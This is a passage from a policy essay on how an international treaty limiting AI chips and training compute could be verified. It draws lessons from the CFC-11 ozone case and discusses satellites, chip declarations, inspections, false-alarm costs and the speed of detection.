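Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement. They propose six "layers" of verification, and they think any one of them could verify compliance if fully developed. Three are technical: security features built into chips, devices that intercept data traveling between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence work.

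Baker and colleagues leave satellite images and inspections of suspected sites out of their six verification methods because a determined government could evade both, for example by building underwater or spreading the training over many small sites. But meters and data taps cannot monitor a cluster that nobody has found. To find hidden sites, they rely on people and on records of who has held each chip since it left the factory.

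Satellites can make leaks from insiders more likely. A government that builds a data center underwater to hide it from satellites may have to hire one of the few companies that know how, and that company's employees could talk. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 names 287 contributors, not counting Microsoft's staff, so a project of that size would be hard to keep secret. Baker and colleagues warn that leaks will become less likely as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

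Scher and colleagues rate satellites "very useful" for finding foreign clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, unreliable at 1,000 and no help at 100. They rate whistleblowers very useful at every size down to 16. Like Baker and colleagues, they expect satellites to find a large data center built in the open, but don't rely on them to catch a government that hides its chips well.

### Declaration, alarm, inspection

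The CFC-11 case suggests an arrangement with three steps. Governments declare what they have, someone they do not control takes a measurement, and a mismatch leads to an inspection. In 2018 the inspection step was improvised, because the ozone treaty gave nobody the right to visit a Chinese factory. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would provide for all three steps.

Each government would have 120 days to gather every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into declared sites that inspectors can visit. It would list the type, number and location of the chips, with serial numbers where they exist, and update the list every 90 days. Moving chips would require two weeks' notice and approval. Broken chips would still count until inspectors had certified their destruction, so that a government couldn't hide working chips by reporting them as scrap.

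Gathering the chips together makes an outside check easier because it leaves less lawful activity that could be mistaken for a breach. Krypton-85 detectors work best near a closed reprocessing plant for the same reason. If every large AI cluster has to be listed, an unlisted one is a breach whatever it is doing, so outsiders need to show only that it exists. However, they could still mistake an ordinary data center or a cryptocurrency mine for an AI site.

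The 120-day deadline in the treaty text is also optimistic. In the draft's appendix, the work is expected to take up to two years for clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents. By the appendix's figures, a cluster of just under 100 could finish six runs of 10^24 FLOP in two years.

The United States and China would do most of the independent measuring, each with its own satellites and intelligence agencies. The parties would promise not to interfere with this monitoring or hide things from it, as in earlier arms control treaties. Relying on national agencies is realistic, since the IAEA has often learned of violations from them, as Baker and colleagues note. But intelligence agencies rarely publish their evidence, so a third country told of a secret cluster would have to trust whichever rival made the accusation. The CFC-11 results, by contrast, were public, so Chinese scientists could dispute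 them.

Under the draft treaty, an inspection would require "credible information" about dangerous AI activity, a phrase the draft does not define further. Every member of the treaty's council would also have to agree. The council would begin with two members, the United States and China. Either could veto an inspection of its own territory, because the draft makes no exception for a member under suspicion. Nobody could have vetoed the publication of the CFC-11 measurements. The draft would work better if inspections went ahead unless the council voted to stop them, although both governments might then refuse to sign.

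### What would a false alarm cost?

If the CFC-11 alarm had been false, China would have searched some foam factories unnecessarily and the scientists would have been embarrassed. A false alarm about AI could expose military or commercial secrets to a rival. Scher and colleagues try to limit this risk by letting the inspected government approve the inspectors and by allowing the inspectors to pass on only information that concerns the agreement.

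They also cap these inspections at 20 a year in any one country. At that rate, inspectors would need 50 years to check the 1,000 false alarms in the earlier example of a national search. Comparing those alarms with electricity records would leave only 10, but checking them would still take half of a year's inspections. Investigators could set a stricter standard for raising an alarm, but they would then miss more real sites.

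A false alarm could lead to something much worse than a wasted visit. The draft allows a government with credible evidence of forbidden development to sabotage or destroy the equipment, by military force if necessary. Governments are supposed to try measures such as sanctions first, but the draft waives that requirement in emergencies. It also includes a presumption that any unauthorized development above the limits is aimed at superintelligence. A government that mistook a cryptocurrency mine for a secret AI site, and believed it had only days to act, could start a war. Air measurements were a safe way to raise an alarm about CFC-11 partly because nobody proposed military attacks on foam factories.

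### Would the alarm come in time?

Wasil and colleagues say that a warning has to be reliable and arrive before the violator gains a meaningful advantage. The CFC-11 check took nearly five years, which would be too slow for AI. The secret cluster of 100,000 H100s described earlier could finish even a run of 10^27 FLOP in less than ten months.

Delay also matters less for CFC-11, because the damage builds up with each tonne released. Stopping the emissions in 2019 prevented most of the harm that continued emissions would have done. But shutting down a data center after a training run does not undo the run, because the operator may already have copied the model elsewhere. Scher and colleagues accept that once a dangerous model exists, governments would also have to control its use, which is harder.

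Even under the draft agreement's deadlines, some violations could be finished before inspectors get in. A government asked to explain itself has five days to respond, and once the council orders an inspection, the host has another 24 hours to admit the inspectors. Under the draft's assumptions, about 2,000 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in those six days. Any time the council spent deliberating would add to the delay.

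The best reply to the speed objection is that training may take months, but a gigawatt data center takes 1 to 3.6 years to build, according to Epoch AI. An agreement that limits installed chips could give outsiders a chance to object during construction, before any training began. This is a good argument for a limit near 10^27 FLOP, but it fails at 10^24 because a training run of that size could use 320 H100s, which need only about 0.4 MW and would fit in an existing building.

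It also doesn't help if a government openly abandons the agreement and uses its declared chips for a forbidden run, a weakness Scher and colleagues acknowledge. Dismantling the world's AI chips and the factories that make them might force a violator to spend a decade or more rebuilding, but they would keep the chips so that people can go on using existing AI. They would let the council limit how many chips the world makes each year to stop governments from stockpiling for a sudden withdrawal.

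### What have governments agreed so far?

As of October 2026, no public international agreement caps AI chips or computing. American export controls limit which chips China can buy, but China has not agreed to them. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI, but neither committed to a limit.

When Scher and colleagues published their draft agreement in late 2025, they wrote that the political will for it did not exist. They suggest working up to it in stages, starting with confidence-building measures. Governments could voluntarily disclose how many data centers and large models they have above an agreed size. Outside analysts could then compare these official figures with satellite images before any limit took effect.
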